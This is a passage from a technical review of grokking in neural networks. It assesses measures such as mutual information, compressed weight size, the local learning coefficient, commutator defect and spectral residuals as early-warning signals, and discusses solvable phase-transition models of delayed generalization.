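The conjecture also depends on what counts as a part. If the parts are the two inputs, a lookup table is nearly as synergistic as the general rule. With 40% of the table for P = 97, each value of a occurs with about 39 values of b, so knowing a only narrows the answer from 97 possibilities to about 39. A network that memorizes the training pairs therefore also has to combine both inputs. Any shift from redundancy to synergy would have to appear among the neurons, and the measured shift could depend on how researchers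 group them.

### Mutual information between inputs and hidden layers

An older approach measures the mutual information I(T; X) between a hidden layer's activations T and the input X, which is the number of bits by which knowing T reduces uncertainty about X. According to the information bottleneck theory, this quantity rises while a network fits its data and then falls as the network discards unneeded details.

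de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, propose I(T; X) as a progress measure for grokking. They trained two-layer transformers for a million steps without weight decay. One task was composing permutations of five objects, with half the table as training data. The other was division with 40% of the table. They give its modulus as 96, which may be a slip for 97, because division modulo 96 is undefined for many pairs.

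On division, the training error vanished after about 5,000 steps and test accuracy reached its maximum at around 100,000. I(T; X) rose until between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, then drifted down and settled when the test error vanished. On permutations, I(T; X) began to fall at around 100,000 steps, when test accuracy began to rise, and settled several hundred thousand steps later. The fall began at the same time in both layers. I(T; X) therefore peaks and then declines slowly, without a sudden jump.

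This result is interesting because the network was trained without weight decay, which could explain the late decline in many other measures. But it is unclear what the curve measures. Without added noise, the input X completely determines a layer's activations T. If every input pair produces even slightly different activations, T also identifies X exactly. For the 9,409 pairs of a full table modulo 97, I(T; X) would then be log₂ 9,409, or 13.2 bits, throughout training. *Information Theoretic Interpretation of Deep learning* (2018) raises a related objection, that mutual information between continuous variables in a hidden layer is in general ill-defined.

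Researchers add noise or sort the activations into bins to get a curve that changes, but the measured information then depends on the scale of the activations. With bins of width 0.1 starting at zero, activations of 0.12 and 0.14 fall into the same bin. If all activations become ten times larger, these two become 1.2 and 1.4 and fall into different bins. The measured information rises, although the layer distinguishes the inputs exactly as well as before.

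This problem has led to a long dispute over whether compression happens at all. *Adversarial Information Bottleneck* (2021) reports that Saxe and colleagues traced the compression in an early experiment to neurons whose outputs saturate, or level off at a maximum or minimum, which can make binning fail. They found no compression in networks of ReLU neurons, whose outputs have no upper limit. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists later studies that did find compression in ReLU networks using other estimators. The choice of estimator can decide the answer, but de Mello Koch and Ghosh do not say which one they used. Their networks also generalized on both tasks, so they have no control to show whether I(T; X) would fall in a network that only memorizes.

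### The compressed size of the weights

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) measures how small a file a network can be compressed into without losing much of its performance. This is based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A very short program can produce a million repeated ones, while a million random bits need a program about a million bits long. No algorithm can calculate this length in general, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit.

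A lookup table should take a lot of space to store. DeMoss and colleagues trained on 20% of the addition table for P = 113, or about 2,550 pairs. Storing an arbitrary answer for each pair takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8, bits. The total is about 2.2 kilobytes, far more than the rule for addition needs.

Ordinary compression misses this difference, because most of the digits in the weights are random leftovers from initialization and training. When DeMoss and colleagues ran the program bzip2 directly on the weights, the file size hardly changed during training. They therefore simplify the network first:

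1. Keep only the strongest channels of each weight matrix, if that takes fewer numbers than the full matrix.
2. Round the remaining numbers to multiples of a chosen bin size.
3. Accept the simplified network only if its training loss is within a tolerance ε of the original loss.
4. Compress it with bzip2 and record the file size.

A search over cut-offs and bin sizes then finds the smallest acceptable file, which is 30 to 40 times smaller than the file produced by direct compression.

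The experiments covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with six seeds. In the networks that generalized, the compressed size rose during memorization, peaked, and fell as test accuracy rose. In networks without regularization, which never generalized, it rose and generally stayed high. The same rise and fall appeared with several values of ε. The main results use ε = 1, which is lenient. If a network had almost no training loss, its simplified version could pass while giving the correct answers a typical probability of only 37%.

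Compressed size peaks, as synergy does, so a low value could mean that a network is untrained or that it generalizes. An untrained network should compress well because it performs at chance, so simplifying it hardly changes its loss. This ambiguity is easier to resolve than synergy's. Among networks that already fit their training data, compressed size is high in those that memorize and low in those that generalize, which makes it a better candidate for an order parameter than synergy.

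The main weakness is that the training method directly encourages the low complexity that the compressor measures. Besides weight decay, DeMoss and colleagues added noise to the weights and penalized the entropy of their singular values. The noise discourages the network from storing information in the weights' low-order digits, which rounding removes, and the penalty favours matrices with few large singular values. Both could shrink the compressed file even if the network did not generalize. The unregularized controls cannot rule this out. Networks trained on shuffled answers with full regularization would be a much better test.

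The curve also depends on the compressor. A simpler version that only rounds the weights gave files about twice as large. It did not show the rise and fall on addition and subtraction in networks trained with weight decay alone. A flat curve may therefore mean only that the compressor is too weak.

DeMoss and colleagues describe the fall as a complexity phase transition and as the central mechanism of grokking. Their evidence comes from a single modulus, so it cannot show whether the fall becomes a jump in larger systems. They also connect the measure to an upper bound on test error, which tightens as the compressed network shrinks. For addition, the bound guarantees nothing unless the compressed network is under about a kilobyte, and none of their networks compressed to a small enough size on any task.

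*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) also reports that several proxy measures of complexity drop together when a network groks. It treats the proposed mechanism in transformers as a hypothesis and says its results prove nothing about the training algorithm.

### Local learning coefficient and feature count

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the set of nearly optimal weights around a solution shrinks as the allowed loss gets smaller. For small ε, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ. A loss of x² + y² has λ = 1, but a loss of x² has λ = ½ because y can change freely, so a lower λ means the weights can change more freely with little increase in loss. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, measured λ on addition modulo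 53 in a two-layer network with squaring neurons. Averaged over 100 seeds, λ rose to a peak, declined while validation accuracy climbed sharply, and then levelled off. Estimating λ requires only training data, but no fixed value marks generalization, since the final value grew in proportion to both the modulus and the number of neurons. The paper's formulas don't clearly predict the decline either. For 1,024 neurons, they give at most about 27,000 for memorization and about 81,000 for a typical generalizing solution. For λ to decline, the finished network would have to effectively use fewer than about a third of its neurons, which the theory allows. The two figures are also hard to compare, because the first treats the first-layer weights as fixed.

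In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) compared λ with F, the effective number of features in a network's activations. To find the features, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a larger list. They then calculated F as one would effective rank, but used each feature's share of the total activity instead of the singular values' shares.

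On addition modulo 53, F dropped sharply at around epoch 60, just as the network generalized, while λ declined more smoothly. F is the only measure here that looks like a step. Bereska and colleagues emphasize that F and λ are strongly correlated (r = 0.908), but their curves have different shapes.

The sharp drop comes from a single seed, in what the paper calls an exploratory analysis. Cullen and colleagues averaged their curve over 100 runs, which can turn sudden drops at different times into a gradual decline. But averaging can't explain why λ was smoother than F within one run. To find out whether the difference is general, researchers would need to plot both measures for many individual runs, each aligned to its own onset of generalization.

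## Which measures move before test accuracy, and can they forecast the jump?

A measure that moves thousands of steps before test accuracy can still be useless for forecasting. To be useful, it must predict whether or when a network will generalize, without false alarms in networks that never do. Most early-warning studies of grokking focus on how early a measure moves, and fewer count false alarms.

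### How to compute a lead time

A lead time compares two threshold crossings:

lead time = (step at which test accuracy passes its threshold) − (step at which the measure passes its own threshold).

A positive result is a lead and a negative one is a lag. Researchers choose both thresholds, and either choice can change the sign.

Suppose test accuracy is zero until step 10,000 and then rises in a straight line to 100% at step 15,000. A measure stays at zero until step 11,000 and then rises in a straight line to its final value at step 13,000. Test accuracy is already 20% when the measure begins to move, so the measure gives no early warning. The lead times look like this:

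| Accuracy threshold | Onset of generalization (step) | Lead if the measure's threshold is 10% of its final value | Lead at 50% | Lead at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,250 | −950 | −1,750 | −2,550 |
| 50% | 12,500 | +1,300 | +500 | −300 |
| 99% | 14,950 | +3,750 | +2,950 | +2,150 |

With the measure's threshold at 50%, raising the accuracy threshold from 5% to 99% changes the measure's lag of 1,750 steps into a lead of 2,950, even though both curves stay the same. Applying the same rule to both curves helps, but the order can still depend on the threshold. This measure reaches 10% of its final value 700 steps after accuracy does, but it rises faster and reaches 50% first.

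Smoothing can also create a false lead over test accuracy. A centred moving average over 1,000 steps includes values from up to 500 steps in the future, so a sudden rise at step 10,000 starts to show at step 9,500. Averaging only past values avoids this but delays detection.

Choosing the measure after seeing the runs adds another bias. Suppose researchers try 20 unrelated measures on five runs, and each measure has an even chance of crossing its threshold before the onset in any run. The probability that a particular measure leads in all five runs is 1 in 32, but the probability that at least one of the 20 does is 47%.

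Even a reliable lead is weak evidence that a measure can forecast grokking unless the measure is also tested on runs that never grok. An alarm that went off at the first step of every run would have the longest possible lead, but it would not distinguish runs that grok from runs that don't. Mehendale and Chopra's Fourier alarm was not much better, since it went off in all 12 of their networks that never grokked.

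### The commutator defect

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, tracked the commutator defect, which measures how much the order of two training steps matters. To calculate it:

1. Draw two random batches of training examples, A and B.
2. From the current weights, take a gradient step on A and then one on B. Call the resulting weights θ_AB.
3. Go back to the starting weights and take the steps in the opposite order, which gives θ_BA.
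4. Compare the two results using

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖),

where η is the step size and g_A and g_B are the gradients at the starting weights. If a step on one batch leaves the other batch's gradient unchanged, the order doesn't matter and D is zero. On a curved loss surface the gradient changes from place to place, so D is usually positive. The calculation needs neither test data nor the finished network.

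Xu trained transformers to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions (the SCAN task) and to give the nesting depth at each position in a string of brackets (the Dyck task). The Dyck training set had only 50 strings. The alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its value at the start of training. Generalization means at least 98% test accuracy at three evaluations in a row.

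Of the runs that generalized, the alarm came first in all 15 on Dyck and 11 of the 12 on SCAN, across a wide range of learning rates. Lead times ranged from 200 to 112,000 steps and depended heavily on the accuracy threshold. For one Dyck seed, the lead was 2,700 steps under the 98% rule but 400 when Xu counted the first step at 95%. For another seed, it fell from 7,300 to 800 steps.

The timing of the alarm poorly predicts when the network will generalize. At a learning rate of 0.001, the alarm went off at step 200 in all three Dyck runs, which then generalized at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. In two SCAN runs with the same learning rate, the alarm went off at step 1,500, but one run generalized at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

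Xu nevertheless reports a law that relates the lead to the time of generalization. On SCAN,

lead time = 0.149 × (step of generalization)^1.18,

with an R² of 0.990. Xu takes the exponent above 1 to mean that slower runs get proportionally earlier warnings. But an alarm at a fixed step would produce the same pattern, because the lead is then simply the step of generalization minus a constant. Replacing all 11 SCAN alarms with an alarm at step 1,000 gives an exponent of 1.21 and an R² of 0.985. The law therefore shows that the alarm comes early in training, which is not enough to forecast when generalization will happen.

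Xu's claim of no false positives is also weaker than it sounds, because it means only that none of the six control runs without weight decay generalized. A false-positive rate would count how many of those runs triggered the rule. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, the defect grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that did not grok, well past the rule's tenfold threshold.

Part of the rise in D may reflect memorization, because gradients shrink when a network fits its training data. If the gradients shrink tenfold and the curvature stays the same, the distance between θ_AB and θ_BA shrinks tenfold but the formula's divisor shrinks a hundredfold, so D grows tenfold.

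### Separation between classes

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, looked for an early signal in how the network groups inputs with the same answer. The inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR) uses the activations just before the output layer on held-out inputs. For each possible answer c, let μ_c be the average activation over the inputs whose correct answer is c. Then

ILDR = (average of ‖μ_c − μ_c′‖² over pairs of answers) / (average of ‖z − μ_c‖² within each answer, averaged over answers),

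where z is the activation for one input. The ratio is high when inputs with the same answer cluster tightly and the clusters lie far apart. The alarm goes off when ILDR exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, with an average of 950. In five further runs, test accuracy 200 steps after the alarm was 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99%, compared with about 1% by chance, which suggests that accuracy was often already rising when the alarm came. Much of the lead may therefore be the time accuracy takes to climb to 95%.

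ILDR's longest lead, 14,800 steps, came from a single run on permutations of five objects. The weight norm also dropped 12,600 steps before generalization in that run, but it dropped after generalization in all eight multiplication runs. ILDR had no lead when the network trained on 40% or 50% of the table. This is not evidence against ILDR, because its alarm needs a baseline from step 3,000 and those networks generalized at steps 3,000 and 3,100.

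Golwala reports no test of ILDR on networks that never grok, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. Calculating ILDR requires the correct answers for the held-out inputs. Anyone who has those can also calculate test loss, so ILDR would have to move earlier than test loss to improve a forecast.

### A false-alarm test on fresh seeds

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, did count false alarms. Their spectral residual measures how badly a simple linear rule describes recent changes in the network's outputs:

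1. At each recorded step, take 100 fixed training examples and record the log-probability of the correct answer to each.
2. Summarize these 100 numbers by 19 quantiles, from the 5th to the 95th percentile.
3. Within a window of training, join several consecutive summaries into one vector, ξ_t, and fit a matrix that predicts each vector from the one before.
4. Keep the matrix's r leading modes, reconstruct the window from its first vector, and calculate the relative error:

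residual = √(Σₜ ‖ξₜ − ξ̂ₜ‖²) / √(Σₜ ‖ξₜ‖²),

where ξ̂ₜ is the reconstruction. A high residual means that the outputs are changing in a way the linear rule can't follow.

Wang and colleagues tested alarms on modular addition with new random seeds. Five runs grokked and 12 did not. They defined onset as the first step at which test accuracy reached 99%, and they took the baseline residual from each run separately.

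| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 times the baseline once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| Above 10 times the baseline in two consecutive windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| Above 20 times the baseline once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | – |

Their main rule was the middle one, which they had fixed as a rule of thumb. Only four of its ten alarms were correct, so 40% of the runs with an alarm grokked, compared with 29% of all runs (five of 17). The lead time is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 142 to 2,426 steps.

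The residual does better at ranking runs. A randomly chosen grokking run scored higher than a randomly chosen non-grokking run about 93% of the time, so a different threshold might work better. But the right threshold seems to vary, because on four other seeds the main rule raised almost no alarms and caught none of the grokking runs.

The weight norm separated the runs even better, with a corresponding figure of 98% in a pool of 22. Some of this may only reflect differences in weight decay between the runs. However, a measure can indicate whether a network will grok without indicating when. When Wang and colleagues set each measure's threshold to allow 50% false alarms on the other seeds, the residual gave early alarms for 75% of the grokking runs, with a median lead of 274 steps, and the norm gave none.

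### Forecasts with the rules fixed in advance

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports the strictest tests. Howe fixed the predictions and failure criteria before collecting the data, and recorded them in a public code repository. Each forecasting rule can use only data from the run so far and can raise only one alarm. It may raise false alarms in at most 5% of runs in which the ability never appears.

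A run that stopped too early might have generalized with more training, so an alarm during that run could be correct. Howe therefore also used runs in which the network had learned the wrong structure and, for language models, runs in which the ability could not form at all.

The grokking experiments covered 466 runs on modular arithmetic and on images of handwritten digits. On the digits, a forecaster that combined several measures gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the grokking delay. In new runs it gave 18,000. Several other results failed:

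- On the arithmetic runs, no forecaster met the 5% limit. Networks that could not generalize showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before generalizing.
- The weight norm worked on ordinary digit runs, but its median lead fell to zero when an intervention held the norm at an unusual value. The combined forecaster failed in the same test because it also relied on the norm.
- A spectral measure that needed no labels had a lead of 34,200 steps at first. In a confirmation test it raised false alarms, and it turned out to detect mainly the experimenter's intervention.
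- Alarm thresholds fitted on digits did not work on arithmetic, or the other way round.

Howe had more success predicting when small language models develop an induction head. This is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. It relies on a previous-token head, which attends to the token before the current one. In 30 models that differed only in their random seed, the previous-token head formed a median of 975 steps before the models could copy repeated sequences. Its timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models gained this ability (rank correlation 0.977). The step at which training loss crossed a threshold predicted the order equally well, but only 50 steps in advance.

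Howe then forecast that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The forecast was correct in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a new artificial language. But halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability, so the fixed interval did not hold there. A revised rule forecast that the ability would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, and this was correct in all five runs at a new learning rate.

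Knowing the mechanism did not prevent all false alarms. In a language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, the alarm went off in all ten models that could not form an induction head. Requiring an early improvement in copying at the same time removed those false alarms. The appropriate rule raised no false alarms across all 33 runs without the ability, though zero in 33 is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 9%.

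These experiments show that forecasts can work when researchers know which component must form first, but not that anyone can forecast grokking on modular arithmetic, where Howe found no rule that met the limit.

### Intermediate variables before the loss falls

An early signal is easier to interpret if it corresponds to a step of the algorithm. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked for such steps in transformers trained on ten tasks, including binary addition and breadth-first search of a graph. They used linear probes, which are simple models trained to predict a chosen variable from the network's activations. For binary addition, one variable was the carry bit, and for breadth-first search, it was the queue of points still to visit. As a baseline, they also probed randomly initialized networks.

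On several tasks, the probes could decode some of these variables while the loss was still almost flat. This happened both across models trained with different amounts of compute and within single training runs. Naidu and colleagues call the variables "quiet features" and suggest that they barely affect the loss until the network has all the parts it needs.

To test whether the networks used these features, they removed the direction each probe read. Removing the carry from a network that added 16-bit numbers raised the loss from 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.03, while removing a random direction hardly changed it. Removing the first number's bits had no effect for 16-bit numbers but raised the loss to 0.79 for 32-bit numbers.

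This shows that low-loss networks use the carry, but it does not prove that the early version of the feature caused the later drop. Many features became harder to read again after the drop, so the networks may have replaced the early representation with another. As Naidu and colleagues point out, the experiments did not involve grokking. Each network saw its training examples at most once, so training and test performance were both poor during the plateau.

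### When the usual measures stay flat

The usual measures give almost no warning of the jump on parity matching, where the network judges whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity. The correct answers form a checkerboard over the 48 × 48 table of input pairs, so Lin and Wang calculated restricted loss from the average logit and the checkerboard part of the logits. They didn't need the finished network for this because they knew the pattern in advance.

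Restricted loss led test loss by only about 50 epochs on this task. In the same four runs, excluded loss rose only near generalization. The checkerboard's share of the Fourier energy in the last hidden layer stayed near zero throughout the plateau. The weights' distance from their starting values levelled off early, although a related measure had revealed progress on sparse parity.

Lin and Wang then tested how the network responded to small changes in weight decay, which they call pulses:

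1. Every 25 epochs, take the complete state of training, including the weights and the optimizer's running averages.
2. Start ten copies from that state. Raise the weight decay by 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 or 0.25 in five of them, and lower it by the same amounts in the other five.
3. After 500 epochs, restore the normal weight decay and continue training.
4. Record how much earlier or later each copy generalizes than the original run.

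The normal weight decay was 5.0, so the pulses changed it by only 1–5%. Lin and Wang trained 239,260 copies in all, from 70 runs on parity matching, sparse parity and modular addition.

Pulses in weight decay early in the plateau changed when the network generalized, but the effect did not consistently follow the size of the pulse. A larger increase might speed up one copy and slow down another. In the main example, from around epoch 5,000 to 5,500 onward, larger increases led to earlier generalization and larger decreases to later generalization. This pattern appeared about 4,000 epochs before the original run reached 90% test accuracy, while accuracy was still at chance. The weight norm does not explain the change, because it stayed within about 4% of its value at the start of the plateau.

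Lin and Wang also checked whether pulses changed which solution the network reached. They took the weights of the original network and a pulsed copy at 95% test accuracy, and measured the test loss along the straight line between them. A large rise in the middle, called a loss barrier, means high-loss weights separate the two solutions on that line. Early pulses often produced such a barrier. For later pulses the barrier shrank towards zero, but the effect on timing remained.

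They interpret this as a change from a period in which small disturbances can redirect the network to one in which such disturbances mostly speed it up or slow it down. Late pulses also leave less time for small differences to grow, which could explain the result more simply. To check this, they compared pulses that began only 500 epochs apart in three runs and followed the copies for several thousand epochs. The earlier pulses still led to clearer deviations. The two changes need not happen at the same time, since on modular addition the barriers were already low well before the timing effects became ordered.

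The results suggest that a network's state can change during the plateau without the usual measures showing it. Some other measurement of the weights might still detect the change. Training used the full dataset at every step and each copy began from a complete saved state, so the saved state must determine how the network responds. Lin and Wang tested only a few ways to summarize that state.

The pulse test can't forecast the jump in practice, because its results come only after the copies have generalized. It also can't be used on runs that never generalize, since they have no generalization time to shift. The way runs were selected may exaggerate the contrast with other measures. Of 1,000 parity-matching runs, 105 had the required long plateau and sharp rise, and the study used the first 30. Modular addition required no such selection, and all 16 of its runs gave very similar results.

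### How the measures compare

In the table below, "none" under thresholds means that researchers judged the timing from the shape of the curve.

| Measure | Timing relative to generalization | Thresholds (measure; test accuracy) | Needs the finished network? | Result in runs that never grokked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded loss | Leads by about 8,000 epochs in the main modular-addition run | None | Yes | Did not rise without weight decay |
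| Restricted loss | Leads, but bends as test loss drops; about 50 epochs ahead in parity matching | None | Yes for modular addition, no for parity matching | None reported |
| Gini coefficient of the weights | Mostly coincides | None | No | None reported |
| Fourier IPR | Leads, by an amount that depends on the initial window | 3 standard deviations above the initial mean; 95% | No | False alarm in 12 of 12 |
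| Circulant deviation | Leads | None | No, but requires the expected structure | None reported |
| Weight norm | Varies; lagged in eight multiplication runs | 25% below its value at step 3,000; 95% | No | Separated runs well but gave no early alarm |
| Effective rank of the weights | Steepest fall lags by about 900 steps in a transformer | Steepest point; 95% | No | Fell much less |
| Spectral entropy | Rapid fall leads by about 1,020 steps | Fall of 0.05 in 1,000 steps; 99% | No | Fell very far in one MLP |
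| Synergy | Peaks before test accuracy rises | None | No | No false-alarm rate reported |
| Compressed size of the weights | Fall coincides | None | No | Generally stayed high |
| Commutator defect | Leads by 200 to 112,000 steps | Above 20 and 10 times its starting value; 98% three times in a row | No | No alarm count reported |
| Spectral residual | Leads by a median of 1,068 steps | 10 times the baseline in two windows; 99% | No | False alarm in 6 of 12 |
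| ILDR | Leads by 950 steps on average in multiplication | 2.5 times its value at step 3,000; 95% | No | None reported |
| Probes for intermediate variables | Some lead the fall in loss | Better than on a random network; loss instead of accuracy | No, but requires the algorithm | Not a grokking experiment |
| Response to weight-decay pulses | Leads by about 4,000 epochs in parity matching | Stable order of effects; 90% | Yes, for every pulsed copy | Undefined |

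### An early signal need not be a cause

A measure can forecast the jump in test accuracy without causing it, because weight decay may change the measure first and test accuracy later. To show that the measure causes generalization, researchers have to change it while keeping everything else as constant as possible.

Golwala's intervention does not meet this standard. When ILDR triggered the alarm, tripling weight decay moved the average onset from about step 5,570 to step 5,000, and reducing it tenfold delayed the onset to about step 16,270. But changing weight decay affects the timing anyway, and Lin and Wang's pulses show that even very small changes can matter without an ILDR alarm to trigger them.

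In Xu's experiments, a single push in a direction that increased the commutator defect roughly halved the time to generalization on Dyck, prevented generalization within the training budget on SCAN, and had no effect on modular arithmetic. Xu also slowed or prevented grokking on all three tasks by removing the part of the gradient outside the directions in which an earlier run had moved. This removes part of the training signal along with the defect, so it could slow learning for many reasons.

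The size of the benefit on SCAN is also uncertain. Xu reports that adding noise made the network generalize 32% sooner than the fastest ordinary run, but the stated times of about 8,500 and 9,500 steps give only 11%.

Wang and colleagues tried using the residual as an alarm, halving the learning rate when it rose. This did not reliably improve on changing the rate at fixed or random times, and one of the ten runs failed. They also found that noise disturbed the network about three times as much when the residual was high. A measure can therefore identify a sensitive period without showing how to speed up grokking.

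A factor that helps cause the jump can also be a poor predictor of it. The previous-token head is part of the mechanism in Howe's language models, but it formed even in models that could never complete that mechanism. Weight decay strongly affects when networks grok, but most experiments keep it constant during training, so tracking it gives no warning.

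## Do solvable models predict a jump or a continuous change?

Some solvable models predict a jump and others a continuous change, partly because their results are plotted against different variables. Some describe networks that have settled at a given amount of noise or data, while others follow a single network through training. A jump in one kind of plot is compatible with a smooth curve in the other.

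### A second minimum for each neuron

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, studied a student network that learns from a teacher, a fixed function that supplies the correct answers. Each input x is a list of d random numbers, and the teacher responds only to their combination along one direction, w*. Its output has a linear part and a small cubic part:

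y = z + ε(z³ − 3z), where z = w* · x.

The student has one hidden layer of N neurons. Each neuron computes erf(w · x), an S-shaped function of a weighted sum. Training combines gradient descent, weight decay and random noise, and continues to equilibrium, where the weights still fluctuate but their distribution no longer changes.

The order parameter is the overlap Φ = w · w* between a neuron's weights and the teacher's direction. It is near 0 when the neuron has not aligned with that direction and near 1 or −1 when it has.

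The adaptive-kernel approach reduces the whole network to one typical neuron. In a suitable limit of many neurons, each neuron interacts with the others only through the network's average error. That error has two parts, b and c, which are the amounts of the linear and cubic terms that the network has not yet learned. The probability of an overlap Φ is proportional to e^(−S(Φ)), where S is called the action:

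S(Φ)/d = Φ²/(2σ_w²) − (2u/π) r (b − 2cr)², with r = Φ²/(1 + 2σ_w² + 2Φ²).

The first term is the penalty for larger weights, and σ_w² sets how strongly weight decay limits them. The second term is the benefit of reducing the remaining error. Its strength, u, increases with more training data, less noise or fewer neurons.

A simplified case shows where the jump comes from. Rubin and colleagues used σ_w² = 0.5 and ε = −0.3 in their main experiments. If we hold b at 0.3 and c at −0.3, the formula becomes

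S(Φ)/d = Φ² [1 − 0.0286u (1 + 2Φ²)²/(1 + Φ²)³].

The fraction in the brackets first rises with Φ and then falls. A partly aligned neuron produces some of the missing cubic term as well as the linear one, so the benefit of alignment at first grows faster than its cost. As u increases, the minima of the action change as follows:

| u | Minima of the action |
|---|---|
| Below 28.3 | Only Φ = 0 |
| 28.3 | Two more appear, at Φ = ±0.54, with a higher action than Φ = 0 |
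| 29.5 | The outer minima, now at ±0.71, tie with Φ = 0 |
| Above 29.5 | The outer minima are lowest, but Φ = 0 remains a minimum |
| 34.9 | Φ = 0 stops being a minimum |

At u = 29.5 the most probable overlap jumps from 0 to ±0.71, skipping the values in between because their action is higher. In the full calculation b and c change with u, so the transition occurs at about u = 30.2 and the new minima of the action are near ±1.

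The jump is exact only for infinite d. In the simplified case, the hump in the action between the tied minima is 0.0094d high. An overlap at the top of the hump is therefore about a quarter as likely as one at a minimum for d = 150, the size in the main experiments, and about a millionth as likely for d = 1,500.

### The network's error has a corner

When a few neurons align with the teacher, they reduce the remaining error, which makes alignment less beneficial for the others. As a result, only as many neurons switch as are needed to keep the two kinds of minimum equally deep. Rubin and colleagues compare this to compressing water vapour, where droplets form and the share of liquid grows gradually as the volume shrinks.

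Over a range of u, the same network therefore contains both aligned and unaligned neurons. An individual neuron's overlap jumps, but the share of aligned neurons grows from zero. The network's average output depends on that share, so it changes continuously, although its slope changes abruptly where the first neurons align. The network's error can thus change continuously even when its neurons undergo a first-order transition.

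Their version for modular addition has the same feature. It uses neurons that square their input and treats the full addition table as training data. The order parameter is the strength Φ of one Fourier frequency in a neuron's weights, which is the same for both inputs at the minima. The action per frequency is then

S(Φ)/P = Φ − ua²Φ² + γΦ³/3,

where a² is the square of the unlearned share of the target and u is defined slightly differently from before. The last term is an extra form of weight decay that Rubin and colleagues chose to make the problem solvable. At Φ = 0 the slope is always 1, so zero remains a minimum however large u becomes. A new minimum can only appear some distance away, which makes the transition first-order.

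For P = 401, the unlearned share stays at 1 until the noise parameter σ² falls to about 0.227. It then declines to 0.7 as σ² falls to 0.175, and both kinds of minimum contribute over this range. A plot of the error alone would show a corner followed by a fairly steep decline.

This theory describes equilibrium and replaces the training set with an infinite one, so training and test error are the same and there is no delay between them. To connect the theory with delayed generalization, Rubin and colleagues trained 50 networks at each of three widths on 600 examples for seven million epochs. In the narrowest networks, with 700 neurons, test loss dropped sharply after a long period without improvement. The histogram of overlaps also had extra peaks at that width, as the theory predicts.

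These simulations show that the two phenomena can occur together, but the theory doesn't predict how long the delay lasts. The later paper *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* overstates the result by crediting Rubin and colleagues with demonstrating hysteresis, which their paper doesn't test for. Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its history as well as its current conditions.

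### Test error as a power of the time left

*Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2022) calculates how test error reaches zero during training. Its simplest model classifies points on a line. Positive examples lie to the right of ε and become exponentially rarer further out, and negative examples do the same to the left of −ε. The classifier has one parameter, a boundary b, and labels every point to the right of b positive.

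With squared error and no regularization, gradient descent moves the boundary towards the average training input x̄:

b(t) = x̄ + (b(0) − x̄) e^(−t).

If b starts too far to the right, the classifier gets the positive points between ε and b wrong. The test error is

E = ½(1 − e^(ε − b)) for b > ε, and zero once b is between −ε and ε.

Take ε = 0.1, x̄ = 0 and b(0) = 2, and suppose the positive training example closest to the gap is at 0.5.

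| Time | Boundary b | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | Above zero | 42.5% |
| 1.39 | 0.50 | Reaches zero | 16.5% |
| 2.00 | 0.27 | Zero | 7.8% |
| 2.50 | 0.16 | Zero | 3.1% |
| 2.90 | 0.11 | Zero | 0.5% |
| 3.00 | 0.10 | Zero | Reaches zero |

The grokking delay is 1.61 time units, from the moment the training error vanishes to the moment the test error does. If the test error vanishes at time T, then just before T it is approximately

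E ≈ ½(ε − x̄)(T − t).

The error is proportional to the time left before it reaches zero, so the critical exponent is 1. Žunkovič and Ilievski call this a second-order, or continuous, transition. The error doesn't jump, but its slope changes abruptly when it reaches zero.

This corner appears because the data have a hard edge at ε and the test set covers every possible input. The boundary b moves smoothly past ε. A corner in a magnetization curve comes from collective behaviour, which this model lacks because it has only one parameter.

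Their second model supports this reading. Each class fills a ball in D dimensions, and the exponent becomes (D + 1)/2. For D = 3, the error falls as the square of the time left before it reaches zero, so the curve no longer has a corner at that point. The exponent depends on how many examples lie near the edge of each class, not on weight decay or the starting weights.

The same kind of classifier can also produce a jump. Žunkovič and Ilievski tested their theory on a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on itself and its two neighbours. They trained a linear classifier on features computed from each cell's surroundings. When the features contained exactly the cell and its two neighbours, test error dropped by 1/4 in a single step, which they call first-order, because each cell has only four possible pairs of neighbours. With three other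 sets of features, the error approached zero continuously, with exponents of 0.75 to 0.85. Whether the error jumped therefore depended on the distribution of the inputs, although the classifier's weights changed smoothly in every case.

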